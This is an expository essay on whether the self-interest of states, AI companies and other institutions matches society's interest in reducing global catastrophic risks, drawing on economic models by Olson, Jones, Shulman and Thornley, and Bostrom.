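# Do the long-term interests of states, companies and foundations match society's on global catastrophic risk?

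## What would it mean for an institution's interests to match society's?

States, companies, investment funds and foundations make most of the decisions that raise or lower the chance of a global catastrophe. Nine states hold an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, and all nine kept modernising their arsenals in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Companies produce over 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). States also decide which dangerous activities are legal and pay for defences such as vaccine research and disease surveillance.

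States, companies and foundations are all institutions, meaning organisations that outlast the people who run them, so they can start work that none of their present staff will see finished. Utrecht University's *Longtermism and Institutional Change* points out that effective political institutions can last for hundreds of years and carry out projects for generations not yet born. But states do end, after 326 years on average and only about 155 for the largest, according to the scholar Luke Kemp, quoted in the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*.

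An institution could plan carefully for a century and still expose everyone else to a danger they would never accept, because it plans only around its own losses. Self-interest may therefore not lead long-lived institutions to protect the future, even if they plan further ahead.

### What counts as an institution's interest

An institution's interest is whatever makes it better off, such as survival, revenue, power or progress on its mission. This can differ from what its leaders want and from its stated goals. A head of government who expects to lose office may gain personally from a crisis that damages the state. A company that promises to benefit humanity can still earn more by releasing a product sooner. The promise changes the company's interest only if breaking it would leave the company worse off.

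Political philosophers often use "institution" to mean rules rather than organisations. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) follows the economist Douglass North in defining institutions as the "rules of the game", such as laws, policies and norms. A constitution is an institution in this sense, but it has no revenue to protect and cannot itself be better or worse off, so the question of whether an institution's interests match society's only makes sense for organisations.

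Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across the world. Congress added a similar definition to *Title 6* of the U.S. Code in 2022. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Existential risks are the most extreme of these risks. The statute limits them to human extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Researchers generally use Bostrom's wider definition.

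An institution's interest matches society's when reducing a risk is worth as much to the institution as it is to society. Any difference between the two is the gap. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, expresses it as an inequality. Let M be the effort that goes into reducing a risk, MSB the benefit to society of a little more effort, and MPB the benefit to whoever makes it. Then:

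MSB(M) > MPB(M)

An institution that follows its own interest stops spending when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in benefits, even though society would still gain from more spending.

Part of the gap comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who have no part in the decision. Safety from a worldwide disaster is an especially large externality. It is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it paid. If one government secures its laboratories, the chance of a pandemic falls for all the others, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

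### Who belongs to society

How closely an institution's interests match society's depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose first that society is one nation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put the cost of a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters at under $400 billion. They assumed, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. They valued the benefit at $646 billion or more when counting only American lives, and at about $517 billion when counting only Americans alive today. On those figures, the United States could justify the programme without giving any weight to foreigners or future generations.

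The result depends heavily on the size of the country. Under otherwise identical assumptions, a country with a fifth of America's population would count about $129 billion in benefits from the same programme and turn it down, even though the programme would protect just as many people.

If society means everyone alive, those foreign lives count too. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but for a coalition of countries that split the bill, the benefits would exceed the cost.

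Counting everyone alive, and nobody else, can also favour taking a risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now living should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. His simplest model gives them 40 more years on average without it. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching the technology carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, average life expectancy still rises whenever

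(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the technology extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure comes from a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, some delay is often best, though usually less than ten years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. These conclusions depend heavily on Bostrom's deliberate choice to count only existing people. He notes that existential risk becomes a central concern once possible future generations count as well.

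The stakes are much larger if future people count. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 more people could live on it, as Bostrom calculated in his earlier paper. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

People who hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view don't accept that sum. They think an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never come to exist lose nothing. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that even if present and future people count equally, preventing extinction is not the uniquely best cause in standard population models. Shulman and Thornley warn that a policy built on the overwhelming value of future lives would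 demand sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could sustain it. A government can therefore serve its present citizens faithfully and still fall far short of what society in this widest sense would require.

### Planning ahead and counting everyone

An institution's time horizon is how far ahead it counts gains and losses when making decisions. Its breadth of interest is the share of society's total gains and losses that falls on the institution. People tend to confuse the two because a short horizon and a narrow interest both lead an institution to spend too little on prevention.

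Economists use a discount rate to describe how much less a gain or loss counts for each year it lies in the future. US agencies use rates between 2 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, a loss ten years away counts about half as much as the same loss today. Over centuries, even moderate rates have absurd results. At 5 per cent, according to the Australian Treasury lecture, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now.

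A lower discount rate lengthens an institution's horizon but does not make it count losses that fall on others. Suppose a disaster in 30 years would cost society $1 trillion, $20 billion of which would fall on one company. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the company counts the disaster as a loss of $4.6 billion today. At 1 per cent, it counts $14.8 billion. With no discounting, it counts the full $20 billion but still leaves out the other $980 billion.

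The table gives an example of each combination, taking society to mean one country.

| | Narrow interest | Broad interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | A company rushes out a product to raise this year's revenue | An elected government answers for the whole country but plans only as far as the next election |
| **Long horizon** | A corrupt elite plans to hold power for generations | A state pays now for disease surveillance that it may need in fifty years |

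The elected government gets little political credit for prevention, because voters see nothing happen when it works. A longer planning cycle could help with that, but not with the corrupt elite, which already plans ahead. Barrett and Schmidt expect a system that extracts wealth for a small group to deal poorly with major risks. They also discuss the fear that surveillance and life-extending technology could let a dictator stay in power for a very long time. More patience in such a ruler might only mean more years of misrule. The economist Mancur Olson held that rulers treat their subjects better when they have an encompassing interest, a stake in society so broad that they gain when society as a whole gains, but his claim is about how broad a ruler's interests are as well as how patient the ruler is.

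The two "broad" examples are broad only by national standards. If society means everyone alive, even a large country is a narrow actor, because most of the people it could protect live elsewhere.

### Five sources of the gap

Five things can separate an institution's interest from society's, and a single decision may involve several of them.

1. The institution bears only part of the harm. Example: when somebody uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the victim suffers and the developer mostly does not.
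2. It gives later harm too little weight. Example: a health ministry lets its store of masks run down because the next pandemic may be twenty years away.
3. It gains from the dangerous activity. Example: a company earns money from a more powerful AI model before anyone knows how to control it.
4. Its losses stop at its own end. Example: a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, whether it does $20 billion of damage or $2 trillion.
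5. Its leaders' interests differ from its own. Example: a president prolongs a nuclear stand-off in order to look strong at home.

An institution that bears only part of the harm from its actions can still be cautious. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much capable AI to deploy when deployment exposes it to security breaches. The firm can deploy less than it would without that risk because it fears its own losses. It may still deploy more than is best for society because it ignores the losses that fall on others. A company's visible caution is therefore weak evidence that its interests match society's.

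The effect also varies with a firm's place in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because the businesses do not fully pay it for the benefit its safety work creates. Both models are theoretical and indicate the direction of incentives, not how much real firms spend.

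Delay often makes the problem of harm to outsiders worse. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, late or difficult to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a harm takes years to appear, the company can discount it and may never be held responsible.

An institution has a special reason to favour a dangerous activity when it receives much of the gain and bears little of the loss. If it received a tenth of society's gains and bore a tenth of its losses, it would have no such reason. The Treasury lecture distinguishes dangerous capability, such as more autonomous AI, from defensive capacity, such as better monitoring. Whoever builds dangerous capability gains profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and later generations. Left to themselves, companies and states will therefore build too much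 dangerous capability relative to defensive capacity.

Tougher liability law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) observes that solvency usually limits liability in practice. Raising the legal penalty beyond what the company can pay gives it no extra reason to take care. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate its victims, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this problem for developers of the most advanced AI.

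Leaders can widen the gap even when the institution has a lot to lose. Nuclear war would probably devastate every side, yet Shulman and Thornley note that leaders often have selfish incentives for brinkmanship. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, managers in AI companies probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

### Why extinction is a special case

Any institution with a stake in its own survival has some interest in preventing human extinction, whatever its mission and however little weight it gives to the losses of others. An institution can survive most harms to outsiders, but a state cannot outlive its citizens, nor a company its customers.

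That interest covers only a small part of what society would lose. The Australian Treasury lecture writes society's expected welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here E is an average over possible futures, u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from what they consume at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption for a while, but extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, which removes all later wellbeing from the sum. An institution doing the same calculation for itself would replace everyone's wellbeing with its own gains and stop at the date it expects to end.

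The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second ends human history. But a state that would collapse in either war would lose as much in one as in the other. Its self-interest gives it a reason to avoid both wars but no additional reason to ensure that somebody survives.

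Making the institution larger does not solve the problem. A world government would bear the losses of everyone alive, but Bostrom points out that even it may capture only the benefits to people who already exist. Future people, who have the most to gain from its restraint, cannot pay for it.

Wanting to survive also doesn't make an institution as careful as humanity would want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from advanced AI, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. An institution that expects a rival to destroy it anyway has less to lose by taking such a risk, and may have much to gain. Better safety techniques might therefore not always lower the risk of extinction, since they could lead the same actors to launch a system they would otherwise have delayed.

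## How large is the gap in money terms?

Economists can put a rough price on the gap because governments already price small changes in the risk of death. Suppose a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to lower their chance of dying by one in a thousand. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the change would save one life. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Society here means people now alive, in one country or worldwide, except where future people are explicitly included.

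### Why the benefits of safety go elsewhere

The inequality in Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture, MSB(M) > MPB(M), only establishes that a gap exists. To explain it, Leigh starts from the survival term in his welfare equation, which drops to zero for good if humanity dies out, and asks what determines the chance of that happening. He makes the probability of extinction, p, depend on the stock of dangerous capability, A, and the stock of defensive capacity, D:

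p = p(A, D), with ∂p/∂A > 0 and ∂p/∂D < 0

More capability raises the risk and more defence lowers it. Effort to reduce the risk, M, can work through either:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first term covers restraint, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that fewer people can build a dangerous pathogen. The second covers protection, such as vaccine technology that researchers can quickly adapt to a new disease. Both terms are negative, so either kind of effort helps. But a society can spend more on defence every year and still become less safe if its dangerous capability grows faster.

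Whoever makes the effort bears the expense immediately, while the benefits come later and go mostly to others. Future people cannot pay for their own protection, each country can leave the spending to others, and innovators earn less from defence than from new capability. Leigh adds two reasons for the lack of effort. First, governments may underestimate the risk. Insurers can price house fires, which strike about one house in 300 each year, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction. Second, prevention wins few votes, partly because a single voter can do too little about a global danger to have much reason to study it.

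If future people count for nothing, their silence no longer matters, but the other four problems remain.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models the innovation problem formally. Investors decide how much AI capacity to install, and each treats their shared risk as fixed. A planner acting for society would account for how their combined capacity raises that risk. The higher risk reduces the extra output from new capacity and makes everyone more likely to lose part of their income. The planner therefore sees a smaller benefit than the investors do, for the same installation costs.

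### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a measure lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and each life is worth $10 million. The measure's value to each party is a thousandth of what that party would lose from human extinction.

| Whose losses count | Total at stake | Value of the 0.1-point cut | Extinction risk worth taking for a $100 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
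| A company valued at $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Up to about 9 per cent |
| A country of 300 million people | $3,000 trillion | $3 trillion | Up to about 1 in 30,000 |
| All 8 billion people alive | $80,000 trillion | $80 trillion | Up to about 1 in 800,000 |

The company would pay $500 million for the measure but not $2 billion, even though the benefit to its own country would be 1,500 times the higher cost.

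Now suppose the measure is to not launch a risky product, and that the launch would raise the company's value by 10 per cent. Holding back would cost the company $100 billion and spare it an expected loss of about $1 billion, so it launches. It would hold back only if the launch added an extinction risk, x, of more than about 9 per cent, the point at which (1 − x) × 1.1 falls below 1. Customers would gain from the product too, but even if everyone's gains totalled a hundred times the company's, they would be worth $10 trillion, against an expected loss to society of $80 trillion.

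The company's chief executive would also die. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death costs the executive $10,000. If the executive owns $1 billion of shares, the launch raises the value of those shares by $100 million. Rich people will pay more than average for their own safety, but the executive would have to value staying alive at more than $100 billion for the danger to outweigh the gain.

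Real executives accept risks that they consider large. According to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to develop the technology. Growiec and Prettner suggest that successful founders may fear risk less than most people, and that competition may make them feel they have no choice.

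Even a company that fully counts its own ruin will act too soon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing for a prize that only one can win. Let I be the cost of deploying a system, π the probability that deployment is safe, and D the loss each developer suffers in a disaster. The leader deploys once the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / π

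A planner who cares about both developers would wait until it is worth more than

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and that the leader and its rival would each lose $100 billion if it were not. The leader then needs a prize of about $22 billion to justify deploying, while the planner needs about $33 billion because it also counts the rival's loss. A real developer would also ignore losses to everyone else, and limited liability could reduce even the loss it does count.

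### How much should society spend on AI risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much it is worth paying to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but it shows that people will pay heavily to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

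That figure would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for spending that works imperfectly, Jones models one representative person who stands for all of society. This person has an income y, spends x on safety, consumes the rest (c = y − x), and chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

Here δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises, V is the value of the person's remaining life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The baseline inputs are:

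- a 1 per cent chance of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years
- half of that risk is removable
- spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part
- an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption
- future people count for nothing.

With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk reduces the recommended spending to 8.3 per cent of GDP. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, again giving future people no weight. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was very low or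 spending did little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These percentages look too high on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, after adjusting for age and discounting, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. He appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

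Charging for all ten years reduces the baseline answer to zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably also too high. Heavy spending can still make sense if the risk is larger or safety work is more effective. With a 5 per cent risk and the other inputs unchanged, the corrected answer is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. A risk of that size is within the range of expert opinion. In a survey that Leigh cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, though these estimates were not specifically for the next decade.

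Jones's calculation also covers only society's side of the gap, because his representative person bears all the losses. An AI company bears a tiny share of them, so it has less reason to prevent them. Jones says the AI labs' actions have "huge externalities".

### What would a self-interested America pay?

Shulman and Thornley make a stronger case for spending than Jones does because they assume that money reduces risk much more effectively. On Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion programme to lower it by at least 0.1 points, which is about 30 times as much per dollar. This may be partly because their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, and starts with measures that governments have neglected.

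Most of the money would go towards countering biological threats. The proposal doubles a five-year, $88.2 billion request from the Biden administration to cover a decade. It adds a national system for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, which would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. It also allows up to $10 billion each for nuclear and AI risks. The total is about $320 billion, below the $400 billion limit.

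They then work out the benefit to Americans in four steps.

1. A catastrophe that kills at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying.
2. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
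4. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years gives the total of $646 billion, about 80 per cent of which goes to Americans alive today.

On the same assumptions, a government that cared only about living Americans should pay no more than $517 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, however much the cut would help foreigners or future people. This limit is much higher under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic. If the programme lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit to Americans is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

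Actual spending is far below either figure. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and has added little since. They put spending to prevent AI catastrophes at under $100 million a year, but that figure is based on an estimate for 2020 and is probably out of date.

If Shulman and Thornley's estimates are even roughly right, a nation that counted only its own living citizens would spend far more than America does, so disregard for the far future cannot explain much of the shortfall. Political incentives explain it better. They argue that although many people would benefit from a safer world, working for one is in few people's self-interest. A politician who takes up the cause bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit.

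Concern for future people would still add some things to the list, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them by as much as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. If that were $5 a year per American, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

They doubt that spending far more than this would achieve much, because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading beyond a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the second chance then removes only a quarter of a point, because less risk remains. The argument is sound for measures that work in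 sequence like this, but it would fail if an expensive measure guarded against a danger that the cheap ones missed.

### How far can the figures be trusted?

The probabilities are the weakest inputs. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade, and their programme would need to remove only about a twentieth of that. If the true risk were 0.2 per cent per decade, the same programme would have to remove half. For AI alone, the expert guesses that Growiec and Prettner collect range from zero to almost 100 per cent.

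The case for pandemic spending depends much less on guesswork. Outbreaks as damaging as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such an outbreak from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the programme costs. The other parts have no comparable evidence behind them. On the cautious assumptions, the whole programme returns only about $1.60 for each dollar, so it could pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its measures would fail one on their own.

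The value of a statistical life is lower in poorer countries because it reflects what people can afford. The worked example's $80 trillion implies that each person on Earth would pay $10,000 for a 0.1-point cut in risk, and many people do not earn that much in a year. If the value were $2 million for everyone outside the country of 300 million, the world total would fall to about $18 trillion. The country's share of the benefit would rise from about 4 per cent to 16 per cent, so its interests would appear closer to the world's, even though the same number of people would be in danger. Using one value for everyone avoids this, but it is a moral choice about whose lives count and does not measure what people would pay.

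A country with a fifth of America's population would turn down Shulman and Thornley's programme even if it valued each life as highly as America does. If it also valued each life at a fifth of the American figure, it would count only about $26 billion in benefits. Governments can choose to count effects on foreigners too. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

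The monetary values that economists place on reducing small, separate risks of death also may not apply to extinction. Economists derive them from choices such as how much extra pay people want for a slightly more dangerous job. Those workers expect their families and everyone else to live on if they die. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. If so, the usual values are too low for extinction.

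Growiec and Prettner also show how strongly the acceptable risk depends on what extra wealth is worth. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. They use a standard formula for the wellbeing a person gets from consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

A higher θ means that the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. As θ approaches 1, wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, and with a discount rate of 1 per cent the planner would accept a 59 per cent chance of extinction. When θ is 2, wellbeing can never exceed 1, and the planner would accept only about a seven-in-a-million chance. Both values of θ are within the range economists commonly use.

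Valuing living people's lives highly therefore supports spending on safety, but neither that nor a low discount rate settles whether to take the risk at all. With θ at 1, lowering the discount rate from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk from about 25 per cent to 82 per cent, because the planner gives more weight to the wealth that would follow if humanity survived. Bostrom finds a similar effect when the benefit is longer life. In his basic model, people who discount the future at 3 per cent a year should wait longer before launching superintelligence than people who do not discount it.

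## Does a longer time horizon bring an institution closer to society?

A ruler who expects to hold power for decades seems likely to treat a country better than one who expects to lose it next year. Mancur Olson built his theory of encompassing interests on this idea. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he argues that even a purely self-interested ruler will supply peace and other public goods if he takes a large share of the country's income and expects to keep taking it. "Society" here means the people of one country, except in the discussion of extinction, where it also includes future generations.

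### Why a bandit might settle down

Olson got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. They taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought.

A roving bandit takes all he can, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. His victims then have little reason to work, and soon there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit settles in one territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people earn. He collects more over the years if he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains from forbidding murder, because it reduces the number of people he can tax, and from providing any public good that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. Olson calls this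 stake in the whole territory's income an encompassing interest.

People could in principle arrange peace among themselves. In a band of a few families they usually do, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, as with global public goods, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used similar reasoning to explain why the largest members of an alliance pay more than their share.

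The theory holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power. Otherwise he gains by confiscating any asset worth more now than the taxes it would yield during the rest of his rule. Suppose a farm is worth $1,000 and yields $50 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect only $500, so he does better to seize it, while one who expects to last thirty years would collect $1,500 and does better to leave it alone. Rulers who expect a short reign also gain from defaulting on debts and printing money, and a ruler with no stake in the future behaves like a roving bandit.

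Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want their king to live long. Olson thinks hereditary succession helped too, because a king who cares about his heir plans beyond his own death. But an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, since no court can hold him to them. People invest less if they fear that he or his successor will confiscate their property. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property and contracts.

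Elected leaders often have even shorter terms than autocrats, but Olson argues that courts and laws outlast them. In stable democracies people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which shows that they expect the law to protect property long after today's leaders have gone. A state can therefore have a longer horizon than anyone who runs it. This works well for promises that a court can enforce, but does much less for pandemic preparation, because usually nobody can sue a government for failing to stock masks for an outbreak thirty years away.

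### How much will a ruler pay for?

Olson and his colleague Martin McGuire developed the theory into a mathematical model, published in 1996. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate it. Let T be the tax rate, G the spending on public goods, and Y national income, which rises with public goods and falls with taxes. The autocrat keeps whatever tax he does not spend, so he chooses T and G to maximise

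T × Y(G, T) − G

He increases spending until another dollar brings in only one more dollar of tax. At that point

extra national income from the last dollar = 1 / T

A ruler who takes half of national income stops spending when the last dollar spent adds two dollars to that income. One who takes 5 per cent stops at twenty dollars, and so turns down a project that would return nineteen dollars for each dollar spent. If taxes did no harm to the economy, society would want spending to continue until the last dollar added one dollar to national income.

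The table shows what this could mean if the best level of spending for society is $100 billion, the return on the last dollar halves each time spending quadruples, and taxes do no harm.

| Ruler's share of national income | Income the last dollar must add | Spending | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Half | $2 | $25 billion | $75 billion |
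| 5 per cent | $20 | $250 million | About $10 billion |

The ruler who takes half spends only a quarter of the right amount but gets three-quarters of the possible gain, because the first dollars do the most good. This fits Olson's view that people often gain enormously from the public goods a selfish ruler provides, even though he provides too few.

A democratic majority does better than an autocrat because its members also earn money in the market. In Olson's example, the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one-third, and the majority earns a third of national income. At that rate, collecting one more dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. An autocrat loses one dollar of other tax revenue as a result, so he breaks even. The majority loses that dollar of revenue and another dollar of its own earnings, so it prefers a lower tax.

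How much a ruling group takes from others depends on its total share of national income. A majority that earns three-fifths of that income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself receives four-fifths, so it stops taking more when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25. If its share is large enough, Azfar and McGuire explain, the majority stops enriching itself at others' expense and treats the minority as well as it treats itself.

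Real democracies often fall short of this because narrow groups decide particular policies. Olson estimates that the members of a typical American lobby have less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. Such a group has no reason to stop seeking gains for its members until each dollar they gain costs society at least $100.

A government with a broad interest cannot always make up for one with a narrow interest. Azfar and McGuire imagine an autocrat who lets a region elect its own government, with power to tax and to provide extra public goods. They find that the elected government would do neither, because the autocrat has already set taxes so high that another tax would hurt residents more than the extra public goods would help them.

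### A large share of income is not a large share of welfare

By Olson's rule, an autocrat who took 90 per cent of national income would pay for almost every public good that raised it. He would also leave his subjects very poor. His interests would match society's on the size of the economy, but not necessarily on how income is shared. In *Remembering Mancur Olson* (2015), McGuire recalls asking Olson around 1970 about world government, which would have the broadest interest of all. McGuire hoped it might end war, but Olson thought it a bad idea because rulers without competitors could suppress and exploit everyone.

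The difference between income and welfare matters especially for catastrophes. Olson's ruler values a subject's life only for the taxes it brings. American output is roughly $90,000 per person per year. A ruler who took half of that for 40 years would collect $1.8 million, less than a fifth of the $10 million at which American agencies value a statistical life. If a pandemic mostly killed retired people, he would lose very little revenue. A ruler with half the income can therefore have much less than half of society's interest in preventing deaths.

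High public spending is also weak evidence that a ruler's interests match society's. McGuire (2015) shows in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* that an autocrat's heavy taxes can shrink the tax base so much that the autocrat invests more in public goods than a gentler government would, to make up some of the loss.

### Can patience make up for a narrow interest?

The models of McGuire and Olson measure how broad a ruler's interest is but have no explicit time dimension. Adding one takes a small extra step. If a benefit arrives in the future, the ruler multiplies it by a weight, d, which is lower the more he discounts the future. For a share of national income s, he stops when

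extra national income from the last dollar = 1 / (s × d)

The next table applies this to a public good that pays off in 30 years.

| Share of national income | Return required at a 5 per cent discount rate | Return required with no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $4.30 | $1 |
| Half | $8.60 | $2 |
| 5 per cent | $86 | $20 |
| 1 per cent | $432 | $100 |

Patience lowers the required return in every row, but never below 1 / s. A perfectly patient ruler with 5 per cent of national income still requires more than twice the return that an impatient ruler with half of it does. The legal scholar Mark Roe makes a related argument that companies can harm outsiders out of self-interest even when they plan far ahead.

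The risk of losing power can discourage a ruler from investing as much as impatience does. If the ruler with half of national income does not discount the future but has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, he has about a 4 per cent chance of still ruling in 30 years. He would require a return of about $47 on each dollar invested, unless he cared about what his successors received. Making his power more secure should therefore lead to much more investment, as long as the investment does not itself put him in danger.

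### When progress threatens the ruler

Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, drops the assumption that a ruler's power stays secure whatever he builds. Roads and other public works make a country richer, but they can also help opponents organise. Robinson models an elite that holds power and a rival group that wants it. The elite receives a share s of national income, pays for infrastructure, and keeps investing until

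s × extra income from another dollar = 1 + β × extra chance of losing power × (value of being in power − value of being out of it)

Here β is the weight the elite gives to the future. If infrastructure had no effect on the chance of losing power, everything after the 1 would disappear, leaving Olson's rule. Otherwise, a higher β makes the elite more cautious about investing, both directly and because a patient elite places more value on staying in power.

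Suppose a road costs $1 billion and adds $2 billion to national income. An elite that receives 80 per cent of the added income gains $1.6 billion, or $600 million after paying for the road. But the road also raises the elite's chance of losing power by one percentage point. A patient elite that values staying in power at $100 billion expects to lose $1 billion that way, so it does not build the road. An impatient elite that values staying in power at $20 billion expects to lose only $200 million, so it builds the road.

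A broader interest can backfire for the same reason. An elite with a larger share of national income gains more from each road, but also loses more if it falls from power. Robinson finds that a larger share clearly helps only while the benefits of power are so small that nobody outside the elite wants to take power.

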